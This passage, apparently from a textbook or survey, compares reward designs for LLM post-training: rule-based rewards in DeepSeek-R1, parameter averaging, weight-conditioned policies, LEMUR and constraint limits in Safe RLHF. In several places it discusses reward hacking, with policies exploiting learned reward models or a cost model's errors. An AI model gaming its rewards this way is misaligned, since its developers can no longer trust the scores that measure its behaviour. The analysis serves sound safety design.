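DeepSeek chose rewards by type of task and stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason about mathematics, code and logic, as the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores. One is for a correct answer, and the other is for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The team used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, for either final answers or individual steps, because it had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning.

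The full DeepSeek-R1 model needed learned rewards for tasks other than reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model's first stage of reinforcement learning covered only reasoning and used rules for accuracy, format and consistent language. A later stage covered all types of task, adding learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety but keeping the rule-based rewards for reasoning. The survey argues that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had established the model's reasoning ability.

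Training reasoning without learned rewards removes one source of reward hacking, but training for helpfulness and safety still needs them, and those are the hardest qualities to measure. Yuan and colleagues found that rule-based rewards can also fail when a trainer adds them together.

### Training for several trade-offs and choosing later

Limits and gates fix the trade-off before training ends. When people want different things, a developer can instead produce several policies and let users choose. *Rewarded soups* trains one policy for each goal from a shared starting point, then takes weighted averages of their parameters. If a parameter is 0.20 in a policy trained for helpfulness and 0.40 in one trained for brevity, a mixture with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 sets it to 0.26. Two training runs can produce any number of mixtures, while training a separate policy for each of eleven weightings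 would take eleven runs. However, a mixture whose parameters are halfway between those of two policies may not score halfway between them, so the developer has to test the mixtures people will use.

Another approach is to train a single policy that takes the weights as part of its input. During training, each prompt comes with different weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, and the trainer uses the same weights to compute the reward. A user can then change the balance without changing the model's parameters. However, the policy has to learn the whole range of behaviours, and it may respond poorly to weights that were rare in training.

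Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, extend this work to goals that have no known reward function. They learn a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons and train six policies on different weighted sums of these rewards. All six policies learn from a shared store of experience, and the method adjusts the weights during training to spread the policies across the useful trade-offs. After training, each person picks the policy that suits them best.

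Most of the tests used simulated robots, with programs acting as the teachers. In one task, the first teacher preferred fast running and the second preferred a slow gait that saved energy. LEMUR came closest to the results of training on the teachers' true preferences. Pooling all the comparisons in one reward model, or averaging the separate rewards, led to little progress.

The evaluation favours LEMUR over methods that produce one policy, because LEMUR trains six and each teacher's result comes from the one that serves that teacher best. A fast policy and a slow one would together score well for both teachers, even if none of the six was a good compromise. The comparison with PbMORL, which also trains six policies, is fairer. It uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. LEMUR scored 3.67 million and PbMORL 2.27 million on a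 hopping robot, but the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other on the other three tasks.

Adikari and colleagues also supplied human preferences themselves, with two teachers each making 200 comparisons in less than half an hour. This suggests that collecting separate feedback can be practical for simple movements, but it does not show that the method would work for language models. The main version also relies on weighted sums, so none of its policies would give the patient the balanced answer that scored (0.4, 0.4).

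Letting users set the weights suits brevity or tone better than harm, because a malicious user could set the weight on harm to zero. A developer can control the weight on harm and still wait until after training to set it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the base model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model writes its response.

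### Whether limits are easier to justify than weights

Someone has to choose every limit and gate, and that choice is a guess about the goal, just as a weight is. A limit also implies an exchange rate between goals. If μ settles at 1.2 in the example at the start, relaxing the accuracy limit by 0.01 would gain about 0.012 in brevity. Limits also treat nearly equal results differently, since an average accuracy of 0.79 fails while 0.81 passes, and improvement beyond the limit earns nothing.

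Still, a limit is often easier to state and check than a weight. People who know nothing about reward models can debate whether 3% of responses may be harmful, and labellers can then count the harmful responses. Nobody can check a weight of 2 on a cost model this way, because its effect depends on the scales of the scores and on the policy. The multiplier is also useful to the developer. If it settles at a very high value, meeting the limit means giving up a lot of the other goal, and the developer can decide whether the limit is worth it.

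This reply is convincing for outcomes that people can count, but Safe RLHF limited the average score of a cost model rather than such an outcome itself. The version of the cost model that Dai and colleagues built for evaluation correctly classified only 86% of responses as safe or unsafe. A policy could meet the limit by exploiting the cost model's errors, so the crowdworkers' separate count of harmful responses was an essential check. A minimum score of 0.7 for a quality such as warmth, which has no obvious unit, is as hard to justify as a weight.

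If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier, unless the developer caps it, keeps rising until the constrained goal outweighs all the others. Limits therefore work best where people can count violations and have reason to believe that a policy can comply.

| Method | Imperfection it handles | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a goal, as in Safe RLHF | Nobody can justify an exchange rate, but one goal has a minimum acceptable level | A good average can hide very bad responses |
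| Target at a measured proxy point | A score tracks quality only up to a certain level | An inaccurate target stops training too early or too late |
| Gate or veto, as in Llama 2 | A serious failure should outweigh every other merit | Failures that score above the threshold escape |
| Separate rewards by task, as in DeepSeek-R1 | A policy would exploit a learned score where a program could check the answer | Other tasks still need learned scores |
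| Several weightings, as in LEMUR | The scores are sound, but people want different balances | An error in a score affects every policy trained on it |
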